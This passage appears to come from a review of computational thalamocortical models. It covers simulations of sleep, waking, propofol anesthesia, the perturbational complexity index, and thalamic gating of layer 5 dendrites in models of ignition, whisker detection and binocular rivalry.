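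### Blue Brain's thalamus

Iavarone, Simko and colleagues (2023), in *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles*, applied Blue Brain's reconstruction method to part of the mouse thalamus. The model covers a nucleus that relays touch signals from the body, together with the neighboring part of the reticular nucleus. It has about 14,000 branching neurons and 6 million synapses. The reticular cells have gap junctions, which the project's cortical models lack. As in the 2015 cortical model, the team fitted the cells and synapses to data and didn't tune the network to produce particular rhythms.

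The modelers control the firing of the fibers that carry signals from the cortex. When Iavarone and colleagues repeated a touch stimulus eight times a second, the relay cells usually responded to the first stimulus but much less often to later ones. Activating the cortical fibers restored many of the later responses, as in an experiment on anesthetized mice. The boost was greatest for stimuli repeated about ten times a second. At that rate, each new stimulus arrived as the relay cells were rebounding from reticular inhibition.

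In the model, a brief pulse to the reticular cells produced a spindle, a rhythm named for its shape because it grows and then fades, without any cortical input. Many researchers had attributed this shape to signals passing between thalamus and cortex. In the model, the rhythm grew because each round of inhibition and rebound recruited more cells, then faded as the synapses weakened from repeated use and the reticular cells increasingly inhibited one another. Removing the gap junctions prevented the oscillation.

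These simulations show that this feature can in principle arise without the cortex, but they don't rule out that the cortex plays a part in a sleeping mouse. At baseline, the isolated circuit oscillated only five or six times a second, about half the usual frequency of a spindle.

Iavarone and colleagues acknowledge that their thalamus model has no return loop with the cortex and contains only core cells, not matrix cells. Blue Brain had thus modeled the cortex and the thalamus separately.

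A more recent model includes both kinds of thalamic cell in very simple form. Zikopoulos, Matuk and colleagues (2026), in *Biophysical modeling of thalamocortical circuit dynamics*, gave core cells narrow projections to the cortex and matrix cells projections about ten times wider. They compared a rodent-like circuit of 600 neurons with a primate-like circuit of 800, which also had inhibitory interneurons in the thalamus. The rodent-like circuit synchronized faster and produced more spindles, while the primate-like one was less sensitive to changes in connection strength.

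Changing the thalamocortical connections disrupted spindles most in the core circuits, but changing the matrix connections did more to reduce the total number of spindles. The core and matrix pathways differ in their receptors, so the simulations can't separate the effect of the receptors from that of the matrix pathway's wider projections. Every neuron is modeled as a single compartment, so there are no apical tufts for the matrix cells to act on.

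## Simulating sleep, waking and anesthesia, and standing in for the brainstem

The thalamus and cortex produce fast, irregular activity when an animal is awake and slow waves when it is in deep sleep, though their wiring barely changes. Much of the difference comes from cells outside the thalamocortical loop. Few large simulations include those cells, so modelers have to imitate their effects.

### What the arousal systems do

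Small groups of cells in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain (at the base of the front of the brain) send axons to much of the thalamus and cortex. Postnova (2019), in *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels*, reviews the main ones. Brainstem groups release noradrenaline, serotonin or acetylcholine, hypothalamic groups release histamine or orexin, and basal forebrain groups release acetylcholine. One group in the hypothalamus is active mainly during sleep. A daily clock and a pressure to sleep that builds up during waking together determine when the animal switches between sleep and waking.

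*Cellular and neurochemical basis of sleep stages in the thalamocortical network* (Krishnan, Chauvette and colleagues, 2016) summarizes how neurotransmitter levels change during sleep. In non-REM sleep, acetylcholine, histamine and noradrenaline fall, while GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, rises. In REM sleep, acetylcholine is high again, but histamine and noradrenaline stay low.

Many of these chemicals act on potassium channels, which hold a cell's voltage down when they are open. Acetylcholine closes some of these channels in cortical cells and thalamic relay cells, which brings those cells closer to threshold, but it opens potassium channels in cells of the reticular nucleus, making them less excitable. Reticular cells inhibit relay cells, so acetylcholine makes relay cells more excitable both directly and by reducing this inhibition.

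### A current, a channel, a concentration or a nucleus

The simplest stand-in for the brainstem is a constant current. In *Global segregation of cortical activity and metastable dynamics*, Stratton and Wiles (2015) fed one into a single unit representing the non-specific thalamus. This unit excited a cortex of 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory point neurons. The cortex excited a reticular unit, which inhibited the thalamic unit, so high cortical activity reduced the thalamic drive to the cortex. Dehaene and Changeux used a similar current to set vigilance in their model of conscious perception.

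With a current below about 0.6 (in arbitrary units), the network usually fell silent. Between 0.6 and 0.8, nearly all the cells usually fired together about five times a second, the closest the model came to slow-wave sleep. Above 0.8, small groups of cells formed and dissolved unpredictably, which Stratton and Wiles associate with waking and REM sleep. But when they added a little random firing, which all brains have, the synchronized state disappeared and the irregular activity continued even with no current.

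Another method is to change the channels themselves. According to *Awake alpha bursting emerges as the dynamic working state* (2026), modelers of thalamic cells typically represent arousal by reducing either the potassium leak or the M-current. The 2,000-neuron cortical network in *REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains* (2026) has a single switch of this kind, an M-type potassium channel that is open for non-REM sleep, when acetylcholine is low, and closed for REM sleep, when acetylcholine is high.

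A modeler can also give the whole tissue a level of acetylcholine and let that level alter several currents together. In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* (2020), for instance, the potassium leak current has a multiplier:

$$I_{KL} = a\, g_{KL}\,(E_K - V)$$

The multiplier *a* rises as acetylcholine falls. Acetylcholine also affects the excitatory synapses within the cortex, while histamine affects a different current in the relay cells. The modeler chooses a number for the acetylcholine level, and the program doesn't calculate how acetylcholine spreads or breaks down.

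The most complete option is to simulate the arousal nuclei. *Effects of Cholinergic Neuromodulation on Thalamocortical Rhythms During NREM Sleep* adds a population of acetylcholine-releasing cells to a thalamocortical circuit. Postnova describes models in which arousal nuclei inhibit one another, so each nucleus receives feedback and the model itself produces the switch between sleep and waking. A 2016 model by Costa and colleagues combined such nuclei with a cortex. These models represent each nucleus as an average, without individual neurons. In 2019, Postnova considered work on joining arousal nuclei to large cortical models to be just beginning.

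Some modelers leave out the arousal chemistry and change the connections instead. *COALIA* (2019), a brain-scale neural mass model, produces deep sleep when the connections between thalamus and cortex are strong relative to those within the cortex. Weakening the thalamocortical connections and strengthening the cortical ones switches it to waking. In *Engineering a thalamo-cortico-thalamic circuit on SpiNNaker* (2014), Bhattacharya, Patterson and colleagues imitated sleep by disconnecting the reticular nucleus from a circuit of about 1,000 neurons. The resulting rhythms resembled those of sleep in some ways but differed significantly in others. Strengthening the thalamocortical loop in one model and breaking part of it in the other both produced sleep-like rhythms, so such rhythms are weak evidence that a model has the right cause.

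### Two visual areas, awake and asleep

In *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system* (2005), Hill and Tononi built the model that many later ones adapt. It contains parts of two visual areas of cortex and the corresponding relay and reticular nuclei of the thalamus, with connections in both directions between thalamus and cortex. According to Postnova, it has more than 65,000 neurons. Sean Hill later worked on Blue Brain's model of the thalamus.

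Each neuron has one voltage but is more detailed than the simplest point neuron. The documentation for NESTML's *hill_tononi_neuron*, a slightly modified version, lists four currents besides the leaks: a calcium current that produces rebound bursts, an h-current that pulls the voltage back up when it falls too low, a persistent sodium current that raises the voltage further once it is near threshold, and a potassium current that builds up with activity. The neurons have fast and slow synapses, both excitatory and inhibitory.

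In the waking mode, the neurons fire irregularly and respond selectively to visual stimuli. Hill and Tononi found that increasing the potassium leak was enough to switch the model to sleep. Without other currents, a cell with a potassium leak and a sodium leak rests at

$$V_{\text{rest}} = \frac{g_K E_K + g_{Na} E_{Na}}{g_K + g_{Na}}$$

If E_K is −90 mV, E_Na is +30 mV, and the potassium and sodium conductances are 1 and 0.2, the cell rests at −70 mV. Raising the potassium leak by half lowers this to about −76 mV, which is further from threshold. It also increases the total conductance from 1.2 to 1.7, so a given input current moves the voltage only about 70% as far.

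Such a network alternates between active "up" states and silent "down" states, as the cortex does in deep sleep. During a down state, the persistent sodium current can bring some cells to threshold, and these excite others through their synapses. Synaptic excitation and the cells' own currents keep the up state going, but the raised voltage also strengthens potassium currents, and the synapses weaken with use. These changes eventually end the up state. The currents and synapses then recover while the cells are silent.

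Connections between cortical cells synchronized the slow oscillation across the model. This suggests that cutting them would leave different patches of cortex out of sync, even if each patch still oscillated. Krishnan and colleagues cite animal experiments as further evidence that the cortex is the main source of the rhythm. The rhythm persists after extensive damage to the thalamus, occurs in slices of cortex, and is absent from the thalamus of cats without a cortex.

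Crunelli, Errington and colleagues (2011), in *The thalamic low-threshold Ca2+ potential*, disagree in part, arguing that the complete oscillation requires a balance between cortical and thalamic oscillators, and that bursts in thalamic cells may help to start each up state. Dervinis and Crunelli (2023), in *Sleep waves in a large‐scale corticothalamic model*, built a model on this principle, with a cortical column and both first-order and higher-order thalamus. Its thalamic cells can generate sleep waves even in isolation, and the whole model reproduces spindles, slow oscillations and the somewhat faster delta waves. The two positions are compatible if the cortex can oscillate alone but the thalamus normally contributes.

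The 2005 article alone is not enough to rebuild its model. Hans Ekkehard Plesser wrote, in an exchange with Maryada on the mailing list of the simulator NEST, that the published description is partly incomplete and contains typos. NEST's source code includes a document describing where its version of the model differs from the published one. A later version, *Multiarea Hill Tononi thalamocortical network model*, adds connections between the hemispheres and has separate parameters for waking and sleep.

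### Three chemicals and four states

Hill and Tononi modeled waking and one kind of sleep. Krishnan and colleagues wanted to reproduce the main stages of a whole sleep cycle, including REM. Their network has 500 pyramidal cells, 100 cortical inhibitory cells, 100 relay cells and 100 reticular cells. They chose these levels of three chemicals, relative to waking:

| | Waking | Light sleep (N2) | Deep sleep (N3) | REM sleep |
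|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | 100% | 80% | 50% | 115% |
| Histamine | 100% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| GABA | 100% | 115% | 130% | 75% |

The percentages are model settings that follow the direction of changes seen in experiments, but their exact values were not measured. With these settings, the network produced sparse firing in waking, spindles in N2, up and down states in N3, and irregular activity with brief local rhythms in REM.

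Then Krishnan and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would do the same. Light sleep required less histamine and acetylcholine in the thalamus. Lowering histamine alone there produced spindles, but they were small and scattered. Lowering acetylcholine in the cortex was enough to move the model from light to deep sleep. None of the changes they made to the thalamus could do this.

In the cortical part of this model, lower acetylcholine increases the potassium leak and strengthens excitatory synapses. Deep sleep required both changes. The larger leak alone silenced the network, while the stronger synapses alone made it more active. In the 2005 model, a larger potassium leak was sufficient. The two models start from different states and their cells have different currents, so whether the leak is sufficient depends on the model.

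The settings also led to the prediction that acetylcholine falls further during deep sleep in humans than in cats and mice. In recordings from cats and mice, spindles and slow waves tended to strengthen together. In a human patient with electrodes on the brain's surface, one tended to be weaker when the other was stronger, with an average correlation of −0.26 across 42 electrodes. The model reproduced the animals' pattern when acetylcholine in deep sleep fell to 75% of the waking level, and the human pattern when it fell to 45%. The prediction may be right, but a single patient is weak evidence, and many other differences between the species could produce the same contrast.

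### The alpha rhythm of propofol

Propofol, a common anesthetic, produces slow waves and a strong alpha rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles per second. In a relaxed, awake person, alpha is strongest at the back of the head. Under propofol it weakens there and appears at the front.

Several thalamocortical models are based on the fact that propofol prolongs the inhibition produced by GABA. *Biophysical Model*, a review of propofol simulations, describes one by Ching and colleagues, in which the drug produces a synchronous rhythm that may block responses to the outside world. A model by Vijayan and colleagues tries to explain why alpha activity shifts from the back of the head to the front. *On the Physiological Modulation and Potential Mechanisms Underlying Parieto-Occipital Alpha Oscillations* and *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026)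 describe two separate causes of the shift in this model. Propofol weakens the h-current, which silences the relay cells that generate alpha at the back. At the front, stronger inhibition makes the thalamocortical loop oscillate at an alpha frequency.

The loop may not be necessary. In *Thalamocortical control of propofol phase-amplitude coupling* (2017), strengthening the inhibition in a model thalamus turned its usual intermittent spindles into sustained alpha, which the thalamus produced by itself. This fits the thalamus model of Iavarone and colleagues, where spindles also arose without a cortex.

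Krishnan and colleagues, by contrast, saw neither slow waves nor synchronized alpha when they started from their waking settings and increased only the duration of inhibition. They also had to lower acetylcholine and histamine, which is plausible because there is evidence that propofol reduces the action of both. The 2017 model may not have needed this step because its thalamic cells were already at a low voltage, which in effect built part of the drug's indirect action into the starting state.

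### Sending a pulse through the model

A model can match a brain rhythm fairly easily, so a more demanding test is whether it matches the brain's response to a disturbance. In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), a magnetic pulse activated the premotor cortex of human volunteers. In quiet waking, a response at the site after about 15 milliseconds led to waves in connected areas several centimeters away. In non-REM sleep, the first response was stronger, but it quickly died out and didn't spread. An expert review, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), adds that in deep sleep the first deflection nearly doubles in size and a large slow wave follows, which spreads from some stimulation sites but not others.

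The perturbational complexity index (PCI) reduces such a response to one number. Researchers estimate the activity at many points in the cortex after the pulse and make a table with a row for each point and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the activity differs significantly from its level before the pulse, and 0 otherwise. A compression algorithm then counts the distinct patterns needed to describe the table. If there are *c* patterns and *L* entries, a fraction *p* of which are 1, then

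$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}, \qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The denominator corrects for the size of the table and the amount of activity. A table of random entries scores close to 1. A response that stays in one place, or that is the same everywhere, compresses well and scores low.

A random table with 100 points, 300 moments and 10% of its entries equal to 1 would need about 950 patterns. Researchers often use 0.31 as the threshold for consciousness, which here corresponds to about 290 patterns. People under propofol or xenon score below the threshold, while people under ketamine score above it even though they don't respond, and they report dreams afterward. The index therefore tracks reports of experience more closely than it tracks responsiveness.

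Esser, Hill and Tononi (2009), in *Breakdown of Effective Connectivity During Slow Wave Sleep*, simulated the magnetic pulse in a model with three cortical areas, more than 30,000 neurons and more than 5 million connections. The model reproduced the spread of the response in waking and the reduced spread in sleep. Esser and colleagues looked in the cortex for a cause, because even a pulse delivered directly to the cortex fails to reach other cortical areas during sleep. A traditional explanation of unresponsiveness in sleep, that the thalamus stops passing signals on, can't account for this.

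They tested three possible explanations for the observed responses. The pulse might push the local cortex into a down state, which would block the signal. Open potassium channels might make the neurons less responsive. Or the balance between excitation and inhibition might shift toward inhibition. Only the last could account for the responses, and it also explained many features of normal sleep.

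Experiments on slices of cortex give more support to the first cause. A slice produces slow waves by itself, and a pulse during them evokes a large response that soon collapses. Adding chemicals that act like noradrenaline and acetylcholine makes the activity irregular and the response more complex. Raising excitability with a different drug does not, which suggests that complexity depends on the tendency to fall silent rather than on excitability. A model slice of pyramidal and inhibitory cells on a 50 by 50 grid reproduced the main differences. Its responses were most complex with roughly normal inhibition and became simpler with much less or much more.

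Whole-brain models show a similar optimum. In one with 84 regions, each a neural mass, a pulse could make the activity up to five times as complex, but only when the connections between regions had an intermediate strength. The pulse changed little when the connections were much weaker or stronger. Near the same intermediate strength, the model's spontaneous activity also switched most between different patterns. In recordings from 15 volunteers, awake and under propofol, xenon or ketamine, a measure of this switching separated the sessions with a report of experience from those without one. But there were only five people for each drug, and the modelers varied the strength of the connections without simulating any drug. The model therefore shows at which connection strengths complexity could be lost, but it doesn't explain how propofol would cause that loss.

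Certain chemicals can make a slice of cortex respond in a more complex way, yet few people would call the slice awake. Likewise, a complex response from a simulation is good evidence that its waking setting reproduces something important about the waking cortex, but much weaker evidence that the simulation experiences anything.

### Receptors in a whole-brain model

A newer model, from 2025, tries to supply the missing drug. Bossard and colleagues review it at length. Sacha and colleagues built it from equations that earlier researchers had derived for the average behavior of a network of spiking neurons. In simplified form, the firing rate ν of a region's excitatory cells follows

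$$T\frac{d\nu}{dt} = F(\nu, \nu_i, W) - \nu, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{W}{\tau_W} + b\,\nu$$

The function F gives the rate at which a typical cell would fire, given the excitatory rate, the inhibitory rate ν_i and the level of adaptation W. Adaptation builds up as cells fire and makes further firing harder. Strong adaptation helps produce up and down states. Acetylcholine reduces adaptation, so a modeler can imitate waking by lowering the adaptation strength *b*.

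F includes the properties of the synapses, so a modeler can imitate a drug by changing them. For a drug that prolongs inhibition, the modeler lengthens the response at GABA synapses. For one that blocks NMDA receptors, a slow type of glutamate receptor, the modeler alters the excitatory synapses. Solving the equations for the connected regions then shows the effect on the whole brain. With changes like these, the model produces activity resembling waking, slow-wave sleep and anesthesia.

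Bossard and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation assumes the cells in each population are alike, and that the whole-brain version treats the regions as alike too. The parameters summarize a receptor's effect without simulating its chemistry. Several molecular causes could produce the same large-scale pattern, so matching a recording doesn't identify the right one. They also point out that a "whole-brain" model usually represents the cortex without the brainstem. This omission matters for propofol if Krishnan and colleagues are right that the drug depends on its indirect effects on the arousal systems. And because the model's regions have no dendrites, it can't show whether an anesthetic disconnects dendritic tufts from cell bodies, as some experiments on mice suggest.

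### What sets the state in the large models

Most of the large simulations described so far use a simpler stand-in for the brainstem than these do, or none. The table also includes the thalamocortical model of the human brain from *Emergent effects of synaptic connectivity* (2024).

| Model | Stand-in for the arousal systems | States modeled |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Tononi | Altered channel settings | Waking and slow-wave sleep |
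| Krishnan and colleagues | Levels of three chemicals | Waking, N2, N3, REM and propofol |
| Izhikevich and Edelman | None for waking or sleep; dopamine controls plasticity | One resting state |
| Markram and colleagues | Calcium level and a steady current | Synchronized and irregular activity |
| Isbister and colleagues | Calcium level and a fluctuating conductance | Activity fitted to recorded firing rates |
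| Billeh and colleagues | Random spikes from the rest of the brain | Waking |
| Kuriyama and colleagues | Probably a constant current | "Resting state" |
| *Emergent effects of synaptic connectivity* | Seven settings changed by hand | Waking and slow-wave sleep |

The dopamine in Izhikevich and Edelman's model has little to do with whether the model is awake. Their two-variable neurons have no separate potassium leak or M-current that acetylcholine could close. To imitate acetylcholine, a modeler would have to change the constants in the equations and hope that the effect was similar.

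In the Blue Brain models of cortex, changing the calcium level has some of the effects of a neuromodulator, but it doesn't alter the potassium channels. Iavarone and colleagues present Blue Brain's thalamus as a model of both wakefulness and sleep, although it has no brainstem cells to switch it between them.

The Allen Institute's model of visual cortex, which its builders matched to awake mice, has no control that would put it to sleep. The whole-cortex simulation on Fugaku has no neuromodulators.

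The human model is closer to Hill and Tononi's approach. To put it to sleep, the modelers raised the setting for the cortical cells' potassium leak from 0.15 to 0.5 and more than doubled the setting for a second slow current that suppresses their firing. They also made the excitatory synapses from pyramidal cells about 3.7 times as strong, and the inhibitory synapses onto those cells about 1.7 times as strong. They raised the potassium leak in the relay cells and lowered it in the reticular cells, as a fall in acetylcholine would. These changes follow the biology well, but the modeler decides when they happen.

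### Whether a setting can make a model awake

The cortex cannot alter the setting that determines its state in any of the models in the table. A network with its acetylcholine fixed at 100% will never become drowsy. An awake animal can startle at a loud noise or become drowsy and fall asleep, and its cortex sends signals back to the arousal systems. A skeptic could therefore say that the builders have only labeled one set of parameters "waking".

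Modelers can reply that they are studying something else. *A Thalamocortical Neural Mass Model of the EEG during NREM Sleep* (2016) leaves out the regulation of sleep because it studies how the thalamus and cortex interact within each state. Changing three parameters is enough to move its model between states. A cortical neuron also responds to the acetylcholine that reaches it, whatever its source. If the acetylcholine level in an animal barely changes over a second, a program that holds it constant for that second leaves out very little.

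Activity that depends on the brainstem can still vary when the brainstem's signal is constant. In the network of Stratton and Wiles, the brainstem current never changed, but the thalamus's drive to the cortex rose and fell from moment to moment because the cortex was controlling it through the reticular unit. The "waking" setting is more than a label if it has effects that the modeler didn't aim for. One reasonable test is whether a pulse spreads in the waking mode and dies out in the sleep mode, though passing it counts for less when a model was built to explain that difference, as the one by Esser and colleagues was.

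The reply is weaker for simulations of surprise or attention. Noradrenaline cells respond to a startling sound within a fraction of a second, so even a short simulation could leave out an important change. Using the same level throughout the cortex is also an approximation, because arousal systems can affect some parts more than others.

How much this matters for consciousness depends on the theory. Integrated information theory treats everything outside the system as a fixed background condition, so a constant input does not by itself rule out consciousness. Under dendritic integration theory, no acetylcholine setting can make a neuron modeled with a single voltage meet the requirements, but a fixed setting might be enough for a neuron with a suitable dendritic tuft, at least briefly.

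A fixed setting is easy to defend when simulating a whisker flick, which lasts a fraction of a second, but harder to defend for the hour that Izhikevich and Edelman's network spent in one state, or for a simulated animal that has to notice things, tire and wake up again.

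## Circuit models of conscious perception with dendrites and thalamus

Researchers who study conscious perception often present the same faint stimulus many times and compare the trials on which a person or animal reports it with those on which they don't. Because the stimulus stays the same, a difference in brain activity may be related to perceiving it. Several groups have built thalamocortical models to explain that difference. Most are far smaller than the Blue Brain and Allen Institute models, but each contains a mechanism from some theory of consciousness, and modelers can weaken or remove that mechanism to see what changes.

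### Ignition

In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) built a network model to explore global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, many specialized brain systems work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections make it available to all these systems at once.

The network has 960 single-voltage neurons in four areas arranged in a hierarchy. Each area has two columns, one for each of two possible stimuli, and each column has 120 neurons, including those in its own patch of thalamus. Feedback connections run from the higher areas to all the lower ones. A single steady current represents the brainstem's arousal systems.

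When Dehaene and Changeux raised this current in a single column, oscillations of 30 to 35 cycles per second appeared suddenly and then grew gradually. They identify this threshold with waking up. Cells that oscillate by themselves and cells that fire at random gave similar results, because a signal takes about 25 milliseconds to travel from the thalamus through the cortex and back, which favors rhythms near 40 cycles per second.

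A single column responded only while the stimulus lasted, even though it contained a complete thalamocortical loop. In the full network, a very short stimulus sent a brief pulse up the hierarchy. A longer one produced a second peak of firing as the higher areas excited the lower ones, and this activity lasted 200 to 300 milliseconds in all the areas. Disabling the feedback connections eliminated this activity, which Dehaene and Changeux call ignition.

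Ignition also depended on the arousal current. At 1.0 microamperes per square centimeter, a 5-millisecond stimulus could be enough to cause it. At 0.8 it took 15 milliseconds, and at 0.6 more than 30. With still less current, even long and intense stimuli failed. Near the threshold, the response was all or none. In 100 trials with an identical 15-millisecond stimulus, the second peak was either strong or missing, depending partly on the phase of the ongoing oscillation when the stimulus arrived.

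The network sometimes ignited with no stimulus, usually from the top of the hierarchy down. Since the simulation was deterministic, Dehaene and Changeux could rerun one of these episodes exactly and insert a competing stimulus at different moments. The stimulus caused only the first, upward pulse if it arrived during the episode, but ignited the network normally if it arrived before or after. They suggest that this is how people absorbed in a task or a train of thought can miss something in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

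The two peaks resemble recordings from monkeys, in which early firing in visual areas is the same whether or not the animal reports the stimulus, but later firing appears only when it does. The duration of ignition is weaker evidence because it depends on how quickly the modelers made the cells tire. Without that fatigue, ignition continued almost indefinitely.

The neurons in this network have no dendrites, and its thalamic cells project mainly to layer 4 of their own column, much as specific relay cells do. An all-or-none response that arousal makes easier therefore doesn't require apical–somatic coupling or non-specific thalamus. Evidence for dendritic integration theory has to come from effects that depend on the dendrites themselves.

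### A thalamic gate between tuft and soma

Whyte and colleagues aimed to reproduce results from experiments of that kind. Takahashi and colleagues had trained mice to report a slight movement of a whisker while recording from thick-tufted layer 5 cells. Bursts in these cells distinguished trials on which the mice responded, including false alarms, from trials on which they didn't. Exciting the apical dendrites with light made the mice respond to weaker movements and increased false alarms. Drugs that inhibited the apical dendrites, or the posterior medial nucleus of the thalamus, raised the detection threshold.

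The model has 90 layer 5 cells, 90 fast-firing inhibitory cells and 10 thalamic cells. The cortical cells sit in a ring, and cells close together excite one another while inhibition reaches farther. Each thalamic cell receives input from nine neighboring layer 5 cells and projects back to the tufts of the same nine, forming a thalamocortical loop.

Each layer 5 cell has a soma and an apical compartment. When the apical compartment fires a calcium spike, the program changes two constants in the soma's equations, so that after each of its own spikes the soma resets to −55 mV instead of −65 mV and its later firing is suppressed less. This makes the soma fire in bursts. With an input of about 539 picoamperes (pA) or more, the apical compartment's voltage can stay raised once something pushes it up. Above about 647 pA, it rises without a push.

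The thalamus excites the tufts directly, and it also controls whether tuft and soma can affect each other. A variable *g*, between 0 and 1, gives the probability that a somatic spike reaches the tuft, and also the probability that a calcium spike switches the soma to bursting:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau} + (1-g)\sum_j \delta(t-t_j)$$

The δ term pushes *g* toward 1 only at the moments t_j when the thalamic cell fires. Between thalamic spikes, *g* decays with a time constant τ of 800 milliseconds, which Whyte and colleagues took from measurements of a slow kind of glutamate receptor. If *g* is 0.88 when the thalamus stops firing, it falls to about 0.32 after 800 milliseconds. If the two steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that both succeed drops from 77% to about 10%.

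Whyte and colleagues wrote this gate into the program because experiments had already indicated that the thalamus controls the coupling, so the model can't be further evidence that it does. But they could test whether a network with such a gate would produce the effects seen in the mice.

### Detecting a whisker's movement

To imitate the whisker stimulus, Whyte and colleagues injected a 200-millisecond current of up to 350 pA into one part of the ring, on top of random background input. They counted a response if the layer 5 cells fired more than a certain number of spikes in the following second, choosing the cutoff that gave the fewest misses and false alarms. The chance of a response rose with current strength along an S-shaped curve, as it does with stimulus strength in mice.

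They then added 300 pA to excite the tufts, or −300 pA to inhibit the tufts or the thalamus. All three changes shifted the threshold in the same direction as in the mice. The table also includes their later simulations of visual rivalry, for which there are no matching experiments yet.

| Intervention | Detection threshold (mice and model) | Switching in rivalry (model only) | Main cause in the model |
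|---|---|---|---|
| Excite the tufts | Lower | Slower | Tufts closer to a calcium spike |
| Inhibit the tufts | Higher | Faster | Tufts farther from a calcium spike |
| Inhibit the thalamus | Higher | Faster | Weaker apical–somatic coupling |

The mouse experiments could not provide the data in the last column. Inhibiting the tufts and inhibiting the thalamus have similar outward effects, since both leave fewer cells bursting, but they work through different mechanisms.

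Exciting the tufts might simply add spikes, so that more trials pass a fixed cutoff. Whyte and colleagues partly answer this objection by finding the same pattern with a measure that combines all possible cutoffs. But they agree that bursting matters here because it makes it easier for a stimulus to start reverberating activity that stands out from the background, and something else that amplified the signal might work as well. The model also matches experiments only qualitatively. Whyte and colleagues deliberately didn't fit it to individual experiments, and its detection rate levels off higher than a real animal's, which they attribute to the absence of decision noise.

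### Switching between two images

When each eye sees a different image, people usually see one image for a few seconds, then the other, rather than a mixture. This is called binocular rivalry, and researchers like it because perception changes while the images stay the same.

Whyte and colleagues kept the same cells and connections and sent steady input to opposite sides of the ring, representing two gratings at right angles. One group of cells formed a loop with its thalamic cells, began to burst and silenced the other group. A slow current then weakened the dominant group's activity until the silenced group could fire a few ordinary spikes. These spikes activated the thalamus, the coupling rose, and the previously silenced group began to burst and became dominant, silencing the other. On average, about 54% of the dominant group was in the bursting mode at any moment.

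The periods of dominance averaged about 2.7 seconds, and their distribution was skewed like that of human observers, with many short periods and a few long ones. Whyte and colleagues set up the slow current and the connections to give durations in the human range, so the average doesn't count in the model's favor.

A better test is how the durations change with the stimulus. The psychologist Willem Levelt described several regularities in the 1960s, which later researchers refined. Weakening one image mainly makes the *other* image stay visible longer. In the model, reducing the input to one side from 1,400 to 1,250 spikes per second lengthened the other side's periods from about 3 to 6.5 seconds, while the weakened side's periods fell only to about 2. Strengthening both images makes people switch more often. Raising both of the model's inputs from 1,350 to 1,500 spikes per second increased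 its rate from about 8 to 15 switches a minute. When both inputs were lowered to 1,300, the weakest level, the rate rose instead of falling, and there are some hints of this in human data. A version with 2,000 cortical neurons and sparser connections also followed both regularities.

Older models of rivalry, made of point neurons, also obey these rules. Whyte and colleagues concede that thalamic control of bursting isn't strictly necessary for rivalry if one looks only at the average activity of the two groups. It becomes necessary for predicting what a drug or a pulse of light would do to particular cells. Their predictions are specific enough for experiments to refute. For instance, exciting the tufts on one side should lengthen that side's periods of dominance and leave the other side's nearly unchanged.

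Testing this in mice will take care because a mouse's eyes share only about 40 degrees of view, compared with about 120 in humans. Whyte and colleagues propose using overlapping moving gratings, which can produce a similar alternation when viewed with one eye. The mechanism, which comes from touch cortex, also may not carry over to every part of visual cortex, since BAC firing was rare in slices from one of the mouse's secondary visual areas.

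### Stimulating the thalamus of an anesthetized model

Müller, Munn and colleagues (2023), in *The non-specific matrix thalamus facilitates the cortical information processing modes*, modeled the entire cortex with 400 neural masses, each with its own thalamic populations. This let them study what non-specific thalamus does for the brain as a whole, which a ring of 180 cortical cells can't show. Core cells project back to one region and matrix cells to all of them. They used human gene-expression data to set how much of each kind every region gets. The correlations between regions in the model matched those in human brain scans only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44.

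Prolonging inhibition to imitate propofol, including inhibition from the reticular nucleus, made the model's regions less coordinated and less sensitive to disturbance. A brief pulse to one region still caused a normal response there, but the response elsewhere was about a tenth as large as in the waking model. Magnetic stimulation in sleeping people has produced similar results.

Next they stimulated matrix cells while leaving the simulated drug in place. One way they measured the effect was transfer entropy, which is how much the past of one region X improves a prediction of another region Y:

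$$T_{X\to Y} = H(Y_t \mid Y_{\text{past}}) - H(Y_t \mid Y_{\text{past}}, X_{\text{past}})$$

H is the uncertainty that remains about Y once the quantities after the bar are known. Average transfer entropy was 0.17 in the waking model and 0.078 under propofol. Stimulating the part of the thalamus richest in matrix cells raised it to 0.21, while stimulating the part with the fewest raised it only to 0.09.

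In anesthetized macaques, stimulating the central lateral nucleus, which is rich in matrix cells, can restore signs of waking, while stimulating the nearby centromedian nucleus does much less. The two targets in the model correspond roughly to these nuclei. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, stimulating the central thalamus of a later macaque model similarly restored more integrated information than stimulating its ventrolateral thalamus.

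The stimulated state didn't fully match waking, though. Transfer entropy rose above its waking value, and a measure of how well each region's past predicts its own future returned only about halfway to its waking value. Too much stimulation pushed the model into something like a seizure. Müller and colleagues also expect that stimulating other widespread projections, such as those that release noradrenaline, would have a similar effect, so the result doesn't show that the effect is specific to the matrix thalamus. The result also isn't evidence about the tuft's role, because a neural mass has no tuft.

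Some of the same modelers have since questioned these categories. In *Neural selection in corticothalamocortical loops* (2026), Munn, Müller and colleagues call simple divisions such as core and matrix inadequate, because many thalamic cells have features of both. They add that different circuits can produce the same dynamics.

### Bursting and integrated information

*A thalamocortical substrate for integrated information via critical synchronous bursting* (2023) connects the layer 5 cell to integrated information theory. The study used a network of two-compartment layer 5 cells whose apical–somatic coupling depended on input from non-specific thalamus. Varying that input changed how much the cells burst. Integrated information peaked when the cells burst together in groups that kept changing, at a burst rate close to that of real layer 5 cells. Whyte and colleagues, who include some of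 the same researchers, describe the study's measure of integrated information as an approximation.

A peak in the middle is not very surprising, because *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* reports that even small networks of logic gates have little integrated information when every element is silent or every element is firing, and the most at intermediate levels of activity. The location of the peak is more informative. *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing* makes a different criticism, that the simulations support a claim about efficient information transmission but don't imply any particular computation.

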